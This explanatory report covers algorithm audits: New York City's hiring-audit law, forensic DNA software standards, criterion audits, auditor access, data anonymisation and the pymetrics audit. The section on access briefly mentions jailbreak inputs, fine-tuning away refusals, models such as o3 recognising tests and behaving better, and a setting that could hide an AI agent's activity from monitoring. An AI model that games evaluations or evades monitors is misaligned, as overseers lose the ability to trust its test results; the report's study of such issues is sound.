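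Most of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed liked the aim of the law but thought it worked badly. One compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out awful. Their complaints included:

- **Scope.** The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Two employers with the same software can reach opposite conclusions. Civil society groups had asked the city to drop this wording and industry had asked it to keep it.
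- **Choice of data.** The city gave so little guidance on sampling that an auditor in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".
- **Guesswork.** The rules prohibit inferring race or sex, but auditors said that people often did it from applicants' names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population has one.
- **Changing rules.** The city switched the scoring measure from the average to the median partway through, which caused delays and extra work.

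Auditors who tried to do more than the law required had similar difficulties. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe turning the legal tests into software for employers. They could automate the arithmetic, but they still list data requirements, the choice of demographic groups and data reliability among the problems.

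Wright and colleagues (2024), working with students at Cornell University, checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. The 373 that posted no audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs was out of scope, which an outsider can't check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The Ada Lovelace Institute, whose researchers worked on the interview study, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer.

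By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 published reports. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the ratios in their smaller collection were above 0.8. The results are compatible because a single audit contains many ratios, but companies could quote the 96% figure while critics quote the 53% figure.

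The quality of the audits varied widely. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was missing. The law lets auditors use artificial test data if there are too few real applicants, and at least one auditor generated the scores with a random number function. Applicants can learn nothing about the tool from such a test. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm failed a tool.

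The New York State Comptroller has since reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same group. The city has promised to enforce the law more actively, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) warns employers to expect closer attention. Better enforcement would produce more audits but would not add a pass mark. An employer could also comply fully with an audit that contains almost no information about its own hiring, because the rules allow auditors to pool data from many employers.

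### A forensic standard that demanded too little

A longer and more technical standard can fail in the same way. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied a standard for software that US crime laboratories use on DNA samples containing material from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample with how likely it is if the suspect did not. An analyst first has to estimate how many people contributed, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio considerably.

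Each laboratory must test the software before using it on real cases, and Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits. The standard for these tests, ASB 018, came out in 2020 and is meant to ensure that each laboratory works out which kinds of sample the software can handle and doesn't use it on the rest. Federal judges have excluded results because a sample was outside the range the laboratory had tested, and one judge counted compliance with standards, including one of this kind, in favour of admitting the evidence.

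Jin and colleagues extracted every requirement from the standard, interpreted each as permissively as possible, and compared the list with five public audit reports on STRmix, a leading program. On that reading, all five could count as compliant, but none used the errors it found to limit which samples the laboratory would analyse.

The standard required laboratories to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate of the number of contributors, but not to measure how often it led to a wrong answer. Two laboratories gave the software the true number, which an analyst on a real case would not know. In New York's tests, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. The standard also required laboratories to "address" accuracy without saying in advance how accurate was good enough. Maryland's report recorded that the software missed up to 16% of true contributors in some tests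 and concluded that it had performed "as expected", although nobody had written down what to expect.

Roughly 100 US laboratories may have such reports, but Jin and colleagues could find only five, all on the same program. Three of the five audits predate the standard, and only Maryland's report claims to comply with it. An official assessor might also read the requirements more strictly. The study is therefore good evidence of what the standard's wording permits, but only weak evidence of what most laboratories do. Still, if audits from before 2020 already satisfy the standard, it can't have added many new requirements.

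### Fixed criteria with a definite outcome

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes a stricter arrangement, the "criterion audit". The auditor publishes a list of conditions before starting, and each condition has to be one that evidence can clearly show to be met or not met. A trained, independent auditor then works through five steps:

1. Learn how the system works and decide what the audit covers.
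2. Collect the company's documents and form a first opinion on each condition.
3. Verify the evidence, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. Publish a report that gives the result for each condition and an overall opinion.
5. Issue a certificate that records whether the system passed or failed.

In the version for New York's law, the company does its own testing and the auditor checks the work. This is cheaper, and auditors don't have to judge tests they ran themselves, but they may see only what the company thought to test.

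The criteria go well beyond the law, and a company couldn't meet them merely by publishing a table of ratios. Eight cover the statistics, including why the company chose a particular outcome, such as an interview, as the measure of success. Three concern governance. For instance, a named person or team must be accountable for bias and have the power to influence changes to the product. Three more require a proper assessment of the risks.

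An audit with a definite outcome gives readers something to act on, which New York's audits often fail to do. Financial auditors have four standard opinions, including a formal refusal to give an opinion. The rules for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act use "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". AI audits particularly need an option to refuse an opinion, because an auditor who lacks data on most applicants shouldn't have to choose between a pass and a fail.

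Six people at BABL AI wrote the framework. The company sells these audits and produced about 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Their experience makes the proposal practical, but they have a commercial interest in it, and they did not test whether tools that pass an audit treat applicants better. They also acknowledge that companies could study the criteria and game them, or shop around for a lenient auditor.

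Like any compliance audit, an audit against fixed criteria covers only the harms someone thought of beforehand, and adding more criteria does not remove this limit. A tool could meet all 14 conditions and still mark down applicants who stammer. According to the framework, a restrictive law can reduce an audit to box-ticking, while a law that is too broad lets nearly everyone pass.

But if an audit is entirely open-ended, a developer can always argue afterwards that a bad result doesn't matter. It makes sense to reserve part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for an open search alongside the fixed criteria. The report should present the findings of that search separately, and a pass on the criteria shouldn't be a reason to dismiss them. If the auditor discovers the problem with stammering, the next audit should include a test for it.

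### Writing criteria that a system can fail

Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard specify who does each task, the minimum they must do and which steps must come first. They also want people other than the standard's users to help write it, because users tend to prefer flexibility. In the setting they studied, that would mean defence lawyers, and for a hiring tool it would mean applicants. The table applies this advice to a hiring tool. Its numbers are illustrative, and the parties should adjust them to the tool and the job.

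| Vague criterion | Easiest way to satisfy it | Criterion that the tool or the employer can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Consider bias | Mention that bias is possible | The auditor calculates each group's selection rate at the cut-off the employer really uses, and any ratio below 0.8 is a fail unless the employer can justify it with evidence |
| Use representative data | Pick a convenient month | The auditor uses every application from the past six months |
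| Address missing data | State that some data are missing | The auditor reports the highest and lowest possible ratios, and gives no verdict if they fall on both sides of 0.8 |
| Account for human users | Interview one recruiter | The auditor compares the tool's rankings with recruiters' final choices in at least 200 cases |
| Consult affected people | Hold one meeting | The employer pays ten applicants, including disabled people, to try the tool before the auditor chooses the tests, and the report explains which of their suggestions the auditor rejected |
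| Identify limitations | Add a general disclaimer | The auditor lists the jobs and groups for which the evidence does not support using the tool |

The parties should approve the criteria before anyone sees a result. If they learn during the audit that a criterion makes no sense, they can change it, but the report should then include both the old and new wording and the result under each. The employer should also decide in advance what it will do if the tool fails, because if it can't name any result that would make it stop using the tool, it doesn't need an audit to make its decision.

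## Giving the auditor access

Once the two sides have agreed on criteria, the auditor needs enough access to check whether the system meets them. Comparing a hiring tool's selection rates across groups requires little more than each applicant's score and group, but explaining a difference between those rates may require the training data, the code and several conversations with the engineers.

### Levels of access

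With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect or alter the system's internal workings. In a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, these include the weights (numbers the system learned in training) and the activations (values it computes while processing an input). Casper and colleagues describe two levels between black-box and white-box. They also introduced the term "outside-the-box access" for access to documents, data, code and staff knowledge about how the developer made the system and how people use it.

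| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and record outputs | That a fault exists, and how often it appears on the inputs tested |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability the model gave each possible answer | How close the model came to answering differently |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis through a controlled interface, without copying the weights | Nearly everything that white-box access can show |
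| White-box | Inspect, alter and copy the whole model | Which internal parts produce a fault, and whether further training brings out hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Read records, code and training data, and question staff | Where a fault came from, and how the developer dealt with it |

Cen and Alur count source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class them as outside-the-box access. A promise of "white-box access" may or may not include these items, so a contract should list everything the auditor will get.

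### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs both white-box and outside-the-box access. Their basic objection to black-box testing is that it can reveal faults but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every possible input. Some faults appear only in response to inputs that no person would think of, such as apparent gibberish that bypasses a chatbot's safety training. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input make a bad answer more likely, which is much faster than guessing.

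White-box access also lets the auditor train the model further. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the model can still have the knowledge to answer them, and training it on a small number of new examples can stop it from refusing. An auditor can try this to learn what someone could do with a stolen model.

Casper and colleagues also give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access can only compare the answers that self-described liberals and conservatives receive, while one with white-box access can also check whether the model's activations contain any trace of the user's politics. If they contain none, the model can't be adjusting its answers to suit the user's politics. But the auditor's tool may miss a trace that is there, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such tools are imperfect.

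Outsiders can sometimes make up for a lack of access. Researchers used an openly available model to develop several of the most effective attacks on two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. This works only if the open and closed models share the weakness.

Cen and Alur conclude that every audit needs black-box access to the finished system. A developer can produce many different models from the same training data, so an auditor who sees only the data can't tell how the product behaves. The same is true of an auditor who sees only the training procedure, or only the model's design without the learned weights. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. Black-box testing reveals few trade secrets, the same test works on competing products, and the auditor can try situations that haven't happened yet.

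Black-box tests can't show what a developer intended or whether it worked carefully. For example, around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". Its own data scientists later found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news. An auditor without access to the formula might have noticed that the feed was getting angrier, but one who had read it could have asked why emoji reactions counted five times as much as likes.

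The disagreement is therefore mainly about who should have to justify a request for more access. Cen and Alur would grant more only where the audit question requires it, because broad access exposes secrets and a standard procedure can't be tailored to every system. Casper and colleagues fear that a minimum level of access will become the most that auditors get. They point out that companies have lobbied to limit auditors to black-box access, and that early norms tend to become entrenched in regulation.

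Some AI models behave better when they recognise a test, which Apollo Research (2026) gives as a reason for evaluators to have white-box access. According to GovAI, signs that OpenAI's o3 model recognised a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of its training, counting only cases where the model put this into words. Black-box tests can still reveal faults in such a model, but good results are much weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Cen and Alur argued in 2024 that human recruiters could hide their preferences during an audit, while an AI system's answers are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. This is reasonable for a loan-scoring formula, provided the auditor tests the version in use, but it no longer holds for the most capable models.

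### Treating an audit as a hypothesis test

To decide how much further access an audit needs, Cen and Alur suggest treating it as a hypothesis test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether data contradict an assumption. The auditor first writes the requirement as a quantity that must not be above zero. If a hiring tool may not select two groups at rates more than *η* apart, that quantity is

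*g* = |*r*₁ − *r*₂| − *η*

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two groups' true selection rates. The tool complies if *g* is zero or less. The auditor then chooses what to presume at the start, decides how high a risk of wrongly accusing a compliant tool is acceptable, and states any assumptions about the data. Next, the auditor works out whether the available evidence could overturn the presumption if it were false. If not, the audit needs more data or deeper access.

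The auditor's presumption about whether a tool complies determines who has to prove what. If the auditor presumes that it does, the employer benefits from handing over as little data as possible, because weak evidence won't overturn the presumption. Presuming that the tool doesn't comply gives the employer a reason to provide more.

New York City's hiring rules don't specify what an auditor should presume about a tool. They call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant", but a significant result can reject a presumption but not confirm it. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair and it is, collecting more data will not produce the significant result that the rules seem to require.

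### How many records an audit needs

Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, which gives an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. An auditor who presumes equal treatment wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Statisticians call the second figure the test's power. A formula published by the consultancy Select Statistics gives the number of records needed in each group:

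*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the selection rates, *a* is 1.96 for the 5% level and *b* is 0.84 for 80% power. The calculation is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

*Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the Cambridge research unit MRC CBU, gives a similar figure of 389.

With only 100 records per group, the power falls to about 30%, so the audit would miss this gap about seven times out of ten. Auditing a tool that selects few people takes far more data. If the selection rates were 5% and 4%, the impact ratio would still be 0.8, but the auditor would need about 6,740 records per group.

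The same arithmetic shows why the presumption matters. If the employer has to prove that the gap is smaller than 10 percentage points, it fails with 100 records per group, even when both groups have a selection rate of 50%, because the 95% confidence interval extends 14 points either side of zero. With 385 records per group and the same selection rates, the interval extends only 7 points, and the employer succeeds. An employer with a fair tool would then want the auditor to have the larger data set.

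An auditor with black-box access to the tool still needs real records. They can invent thousands of test applications, but the results may not hold for actual applicants.

### What reduced or anonymised data do to the result

Developers often remove or disguise parts of a data set before sharing it. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits to find out how much this affects an audit. They built two prediction models from public data. One predicted which of 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend within three years. The other predicted which of 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State had public health insurance. The simulated auditor measured racial disparities in each model's predictions.

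The auditor had one of three levels of access to data:

- **Totals only.** The auditor saw how many correct and incorrect predictions of each kind the model made for each group. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such totals when it examined a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits, and its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.
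- **Individual records with predictions.** The auditor saw the records and either received the model's predictions or obtained them by querying it. ProPublica had this kind of data for its study of reoffending scores.
- **Individual records without predictions.** The auditor knew the type of model and its settings, and had to build a copy. The French group La Quadrature du Net worked in a comparable way in 2023, when it rebuilt a family benefits agency's fraud model, though it had to invent the people it tested.

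Zaccour and colleagues set aside 30% of each data set for auditing and measured the racial gap on the complete audit data. They then damaged the data in various ways and checked how often the new estimate stayed within the original 95% confidence interval. They also created versions with a very large gap by changing which group people belonged to. The table shows results for an auditor who had individual records and predictions.

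| Change to the audit data | Reoffending, small gap | Reoffending, large gap | Insurance, small gap | Insurance, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of records removed | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 95% | 86% | 61% | 49% |
| 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
| Synthetic records, best of three programs | 7% | under 1% | 7% | under 1% |

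Synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble real ones without describing any actual person, did the most damage to the audit results. They made every real gap between groups look smaller, and those generated by one program, PrivBayes, made the groups look equal whether or not they were. A developer could offer such data out of sincere concern for privacy and still hide discrimination from the auditor.

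Adding noise to totals worked much better. Under differential privacy, the developer randomly alters published figures so that nobody can tell whether the data include a particular person's record. A setting called epsilon controls the amount of noise, and lower values mean more noise and stronger protection. With more than 5,000 records, auditors could generally draw the right conclusion even at a strong setting of 0.05. With 1,000 records, they needed an epsilon of about 0.5.

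Small samples sometimes showed bias against the wrong group. In one version of the reoffending model, Black people were 7 percentage points more likely to be predicted to reoffend. Yet in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, the model appeared to disadvantage white people. Sampling error alone would reverse the result less often, so these figures probably also reflect the repeated retraining and resampling in the simulation.

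Removing columns from the data was harmless if the developer had already run the model on the complete records. But if the auditor had to query the model with incomplete records, the estimates for the insurance model became unreliable when only two or three minor features were missing. In the versions with a large gap, missing features made the gap look smaller. An auditor who doesn't know which features the model uses may not notice that one is missing.

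The table's test is strict, because an estimate can fall outside the interval and still lead to the right conclusion. Missing values, for example, caused only slight underestimates where the gap was large. The simulations covered only two yes-or-no models and assumed that the auditor knew everyone's race and true outcome, which auditors often do not know. The evidence against synthetic data is more convincing than the evidence for any exact cut-off for sample size. Synthetic records failed on both data sets and at both sizes of gap, so an auditor should refuse them as a substitute for real ones.

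### Why developers refuse, and what safeguards cost

Zaccour and colleagues report that the Dutch government refused a technical audit of SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud. Refusals can also be partial. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's first agreements with embedded assessors gave them less than the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

Some of the reasons developers give for limiting access are sound. A competitor could profit from knowing how a company trains its models, and Cen and Alur call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial product. Audit data can reveal a person's health or criminal record. Someone who stole an auditor's login might be able to copy a model's weights or remove its safety controls. Auditors also take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff.

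Developers already trust employees with the same secrets they would share with auditors, and Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be the greater risk because competitors regularly try to recruit them. Other fields manage similar risks. In US patent cases, experts can examine a company's source code on a secured computer at a lawyer's office, where they can't take copies and someone logs each inspection. International nuclear inspectors work on site at the facilities they check.

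The table draws on safeguards that GovAI, Casper and colleagues, and Zaccour and colleagues discuss. Most of the drawbacks for the audit are inferences from how each safeguard works.

| Developer's concern | Safeguard | Cost to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets leaving the building | The auditor works on site, on a company device, and takes no copies | The auditor may be unable to use familiar tools, and a second team can't check the work later unless the developer keeps the files |
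| Trade secrets in training material | The auditor sees a sample, since such material is most sensitive in bulk | Rare faults may fall outside the sample, and a developer that picks the sample can avoid the worst examples |
| Privacy | The developer publishes noisy totals and lets the auditor use real records in a secure room | Totals alone can't explain a gap, and the room limits who can take part |
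| Theft of the model | An interface runs the auditor's analyses without releasing the weights | The auditor can do only what the interface allows |
| Misuse of access | The developer logs what the auditor does | The developer can learn the auditor's methods and prepare for the next test |
| Disruption of live systems | The developer labels the auditor's activity so that staff can ignore false alarms | The test no longer shows how staff respond to an alarm they believe is real |
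| Staff time | One employee coordinates requests, and the visit is short | The coordinator can become a gatekeeper, and the review is less thorough |

A well-designed audit can reduce many of these drawbacks. The auditor can draw the sample at random from a complete list. A security team can keep the logs away from the engineers whose work is under review, and open them only if it suspects a leak. When testing how staff respond to alarms, the auditor can tell only one senior manager in advance.

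A controlled interface is harder to get right. Withholding a model's weights doesn't guarantee that the model is safe, though developers sometimes assume it does. Casper and colleagues explain that other information can let someone reconstruct the weights, while a small subset of the weights may be harmless to share. They suggest a procedure for developers to challenge specific requests and have someone else decide. Developers can also give auditors a mock version of the model and data for developing tests, then run those tests on the real version. Auditors should be able to watch, because otherwise they have to trust that the developer ran the tests faithfully.

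### Forced disclosure in court

An audit can also produce evidence for people who sue the developer. The standard cautionary example is the US bank Capital One, which discovered a large data breach in July 2019. The bank hired a law firm, and the cybersecurity company Mandiant investigated under the lawyers' direction and wrote a report. Consumers suing the bank asked for the report.

US courts protect "work product", meaning material that lawyers or people working for them prepare because of litigation. In May 2020, Magistrate Judge John F. Anderson found that a cybersecurity firm's report on the Capital One data breach didn't qualify, because the bank would have commissioned it even without litigation, according to Sidley's *In Re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*. Capital One already had a contract with the firm for this kind of work before the breach. On June 25, a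 district judge upheld the order to disclose the report, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020).

Sharing the report also counted against the bank. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* notes that it went to the board, four regulators and the bank's accounting firm, among others. The magistrate judge took this as a sign that the bank had wanted the report mainly for business and regulatory purposes.

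An algorithm audit would usually have an even weaker claim to this protection, because it is normally meant to inform managers, regulators or the public. A developer could try to strengthen the claim by running the audit through its lawyers and showing the report to almost nobody, but then the audit would achieve very little. However, the ruling concerned only one kind of legal protection in one country, and it required the bank to give the report to its opponents, not to publish it.

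GovAI recommends less damaging safeguards. The auditor can promise to tell the developer about any legal demand for documents, unless the law forbids it, and to ask the court to restrict who sees them. These steps add legal fees and some delay but otherwise do little harm to the audit. Having lawyers review or hold the auditor's notes does more harm, because auditors may stop writing down their doubts.

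GovAI also mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Auditors should refuse these, since a developer could commission several audits and allow only the favourable one to be published. An audit can reassure others only if it could also embarrass the developer, so developers will mostly have to accept some legal and reputational risk, as GovAI acknowledges.

### Infrastructure, staff and documents

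In its September 2026 paper on evaluators who work inside frontier AI companies, GovAI divides their information into three sources.

**Infrastructure** means systems such as the models, the programs that monitor them and the isolated environments that are supposed to contain them. An auditor with this access can test whether a safeguard works. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring, for instance, it found that changing one setting could hide an AI agent's activity, a flaw it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems.

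Staff can explain what nobody wrote down, including which safeguards they distrust. Auditors can interview them, watch demonstrations, attend meetings or read internal messages. But staff may hold back if they fear for their jobs, or move sensitive conversations where the auditor can't see them.

Documents include policies, incident reports, test results and records of what AI agents did. They show how a system performed over months, which an auditor on a short visit can't observe. But they can be incomplete or describe a procedure that nobody follows.

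Each source can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a company's policy requires someone to review every serious alert within an hour, and its log shows that staff reviewed all 40 of last month's alerts on time. An engineer mentions that her team switched off one monitor in the spring because of too many false alarms. The auditor runs a harmless test that this monitor should have caught, and no alert appears. The log is accurate, but it can't include alerts that the company has stopped generating. The auditor learned where to look from the engineer and confirmed the problem with the test.

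Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when the sources are independent. If the engineer who wrote the policy also gives the interview and runs the demonstration, all three reflect one person's account. The auditor should choose whom to interview, speak to people separately, and pick some log entries to trace back to the original activity. Even then, the sources can all miss the same problem. If the company never monitored a system, it will have no logs or incident reports about it, and its staff may honestly say they know of no problems.

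The same approach works for simpler systems. For a hiring tool, the infrastructure could be a test account, the staff would include recruiters as well as engineers, and the documents would include the vendor's own accuracy study.

### The objection that access is not evidence

An auditor can have a desk in the developer's office, a company laptop and every document, and still learn nothing. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this objection. Casper and colleagues largely agree, describing deep access as necessary but not sufficient. They wrote in 2024 that existing tools could not yet explain in detail how the most advanced models work, so an auditor might have all of a model's weights and still be unable to interpret them.

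Auditors also need time, computing power and some influence over what happens next. Apollo Research, which does this work and wants more of it, concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or companies give their findings little weight. Evaluators need to disclose their access and their methods, as AI Evaluator Forum asks, so that readers can judge whether the access was adequate for the methods.

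This objection doesn't justify withholding access, because an auditor can't assess evidence they can't see. But it does mean that a developer shouldn't cite the amount of access it gave as proof that its system is sound. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what exactly someone claims about a system, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

Suppose an employer announces that its hiring tool treats men and women equally and that the auditor had "full access". The claim covers all applicants, but the auditor compared only 100 men with 100 women. A test this small would probably miss a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%, and access to the source code would not make up for the missing records.

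## Carrying out a cooperative audit: completed cases

Very few cooperative audits are publicly documented from contract to results. The most fully documented is the audit of pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games. In 2020 the company paid researchers at Northeastern University in Boston to check whether its software was as fair as the company claimed. The auditors published their contract, budget and work plan, a lightly redacted report, and later a paper written with four pymetrics employees.

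### The claim under test

An employer that hires pymetrics starts by having 50 to 100 of its best performers in a job play twelve games, which produce data on traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. A pymetrics data scientist then trains a model to pick out applicants who play like them. Before releasing the model, the data scientist runs it on a "bias group" of earlier players who have stated their gender and race. This group typically has more than 10,000 members, drawn equally from each demographic group. Every demographic group's impact ratio has to meet the four-fifths rule, and pymetrics said it never released a model that failed.

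Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, divided this claim into five questions:

1. Does the code calculate the impact ratio correctly, for two genders and five racial or ethnic groups?
2. Do the models use gender or race directly as inputs?
3. Could faulty or deliberately biased training data get an unfair model past the tests?
4. Do checks stop a careless or malicious employee from releasing an unfair model?
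5. Does the way pymetrics prepares its data make the fairness test misleading?

An auditor can answer most of these questions by reading code and running experiments. The auditors think the audit succeeded largely because pymetrics had already written down how its process was supposed to work. An auditor has much less to check when a developer promises only to be "fair".

### Payment and contract terms

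Northeastern University's contract with pymetrics set the fee at $104,465, in three almost equal instalments. The first was due on signing in March 2020, the second at the end of April, and the third within 30 days of the planned completion date of July 31. The money went to the university as a research grant, not to the auditors personally. The summary of the auditors' report describes all payments as "up-front", while its body and the contract describe instalments. But the auditors say they received all the money before delivering their findings, so pymetrics could not withhold the last payment over a bad result.

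The contract gave the university "full and final editorial control" over its reports. pymetrics had 30 days to read a draft before publication and could ask the auditors to remove trade secrets. It could also delay publication by up to 30 more days to file for a patent, but it could not otherwise edit the text or limit who saw it. If the auditors found a fault, pymetrics could start fixing it during the review period and have the fix described in the report. pymetrics could share the final report only in full and unedited, which helped protect against selective quotation.

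Other terms protected the auditors less well. Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, and pymetrics would then have owed only the costs and commitments up to that date. The auditors also had to delete the company's data within 24 hours of the completion date, so a second team could not have used their copy to repeat the tests.

Christo Wilson, the lead auditor, writes in *Algorithm Audits* that he signed a promise not to work for any competitor of pymetrics. This protected the company's secrets, but the promise as described did not rule out a job at pymetrics itself, so it was not a cooling-off period.

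### Getting help without revealing the tests

The auditors began with a day of introductions, in which pymetrics staff explained the business and demonstrated how they build a model. The company then gave them internal manuals, source code and eight notebooks, which are files where its data scientists write code and record results. One notebook was a blank template. pymetrics picked five at random from client projects of the previous six months, and added a sixth because its client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness test. The last notebook came with all the data behind one finished model, and the auditors spent most of their time on it.

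Since pymetrics chose the sample, the auditors had to assume that it was representative. At the end, they partly checked this assumption by watching a data scientist train, test and release a model, and the process matched the code they had studied. Other auditors could easily do the same, though an employee who is being watched may follow the rules more carefully than usual.

The auditors needed technical help to run the code and asked for more data several times. To keep their methods secret, they asked only general questions and did not explain their requests. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics knew which product the auditors would examine and that they might use synthetic data, but not which tests they had planned.

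The contract suggests that pymetrics knew more than that. Its work plan describes an experiment with training data from a group that is 100% or 90% white men, which is close to one of the tests the auditors later ran. pymetrics also provided the cloud computer on which the auditors did all their analysis, so keeping the tests secret depended partly on the company not looking. Nothing indicates that pymetrics prepared for the tests. Still, an auditor who wants to surprise a developer should keep specific tests out of the contract and, if possible, control the computer.

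### What the tests found

The code calculated the impact ratio correctly, and the models did not use gender or race as inputs. To see whether a dishonest employer could get a biased model released, the auditors altered the data that an employer supplies about its best performers. In one attack, they included far too many white men. They never got an unfair model past the test. Sometimes the software stopped because it could not find a model that met the four-fifths rule, and in other cases it found one that complied despite the biased data.

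The auditors found weaker safeguards against misuse by pymetrics's own staff. Nothing in the software prevented a data scientist from skipping the fairness test and uploading a model, and the live system did not repeat the test. pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed before release. The auditors considered this reasonable protection, since two people would have to conspire to release a biased model on purpose.

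The most detailed tests concerned missing data. When players skipped a game or lost their connection, pymetrics filled each gap with the median value for all players. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues found in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that Black players tended to have more gaps. Demographic groups also played differently, so the median could misrepresent them.

To find out how much this mattered, the auditors took 8,120 players with complete data, deleted between 10% and 50% of the values, and filled the gaps with seven methods. The company's method reproduced the original data least accurately. The auditors then used each method to prepare the test data and recalculated the impact ratios for pymetrics's finished model. The model met the four-fifths rule with every method, even when they assumed an employer would accept only the top fifth of players.

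The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, within the limits they had stated. The case is evidence that a cooperative audit can verify a claim in depth. It provides little evidence about whether cooperation gets faults fixed, because the auditors did not report any fault that the company then repaired.

The two published accounts differ on one point. The paper written with pymetrics employees says that the auditors trained new models with other ways of filling gaps, but found none that outperformed the original in fairness or accuracy. The auditors' own report includes the figures, which the joint paper omits, and describes one of the new models as the "fairest" overall, although it missed more of the strong performers. Another was about as fair as the original and slightly better at finding strong performers. The auditors warned that these results might not hold for other data. But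 someone who read only the joint paper would not learn that a fairer model existed, which is a good reason for auditors to publish their own report.

### The objections to payment and scope

The signatories of the open letter objected to pymetrics' funding of the audit and to its employees' names on the paper. Wilson and colleagues answer the second objection by saying that pymetrics contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results. They agree that payment raises legitimate doubts, but argue that if only free audits counted as objective, many academics and journalists could not afford to do them, and graduate students would end up working without pay.

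This is a good argument for paying auditors, but it does not show that the company under audit should pay them. Wilson and colleagues mention government and foundation grants as neutral sources of funding but say that many auditors lack them. Sending the money through the university and publishing the contract were therefore sensible precautions, although they reduced the conflict of interest without removing it.

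The scope is a more serious problem. Before the audit began, the auditors agreed not to question pymetrics's choice of the four-fifths rule or to examine combinations of groups, such as Black women. They also left out:

- whether the games measure anything that predicts job performance
- models that pymetrics had customised for particular clients
- the company's yearly fairness checks on models already in use
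- privacy and security.

Wilson and colleagues reply that regulators themselves had proposed the four-fifths rule, and that as computer scientists they were not competent to judge psychological tests. They add that pymetrics had wanted to look at combinations of groups, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that the law did not recognise could have led to a legal dispute. They also think an audit needs agreed criteria to have a clear objective.

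These are fair reasons for a narrow audit, but its result still covers only what was tested. Wilson told HR Brew (2022) that pymetrics had passed overall, but stressed that the audit had not tested whether the games were valid. For an applicant who loses a job because of a game, its validity may be the most important question.

### What happened with real applicants

Pymetrics later gave data to another group of researchers, so the audit can be compared with what happened in use. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit, restrict or veto the research.

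With all applications pooled, pymetrics met the four-fifths rule. Its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, and pooling can hide large differences between jobs. For example, if the model for one job recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, and the model for another does the reverse, each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the pooled rates are identical.

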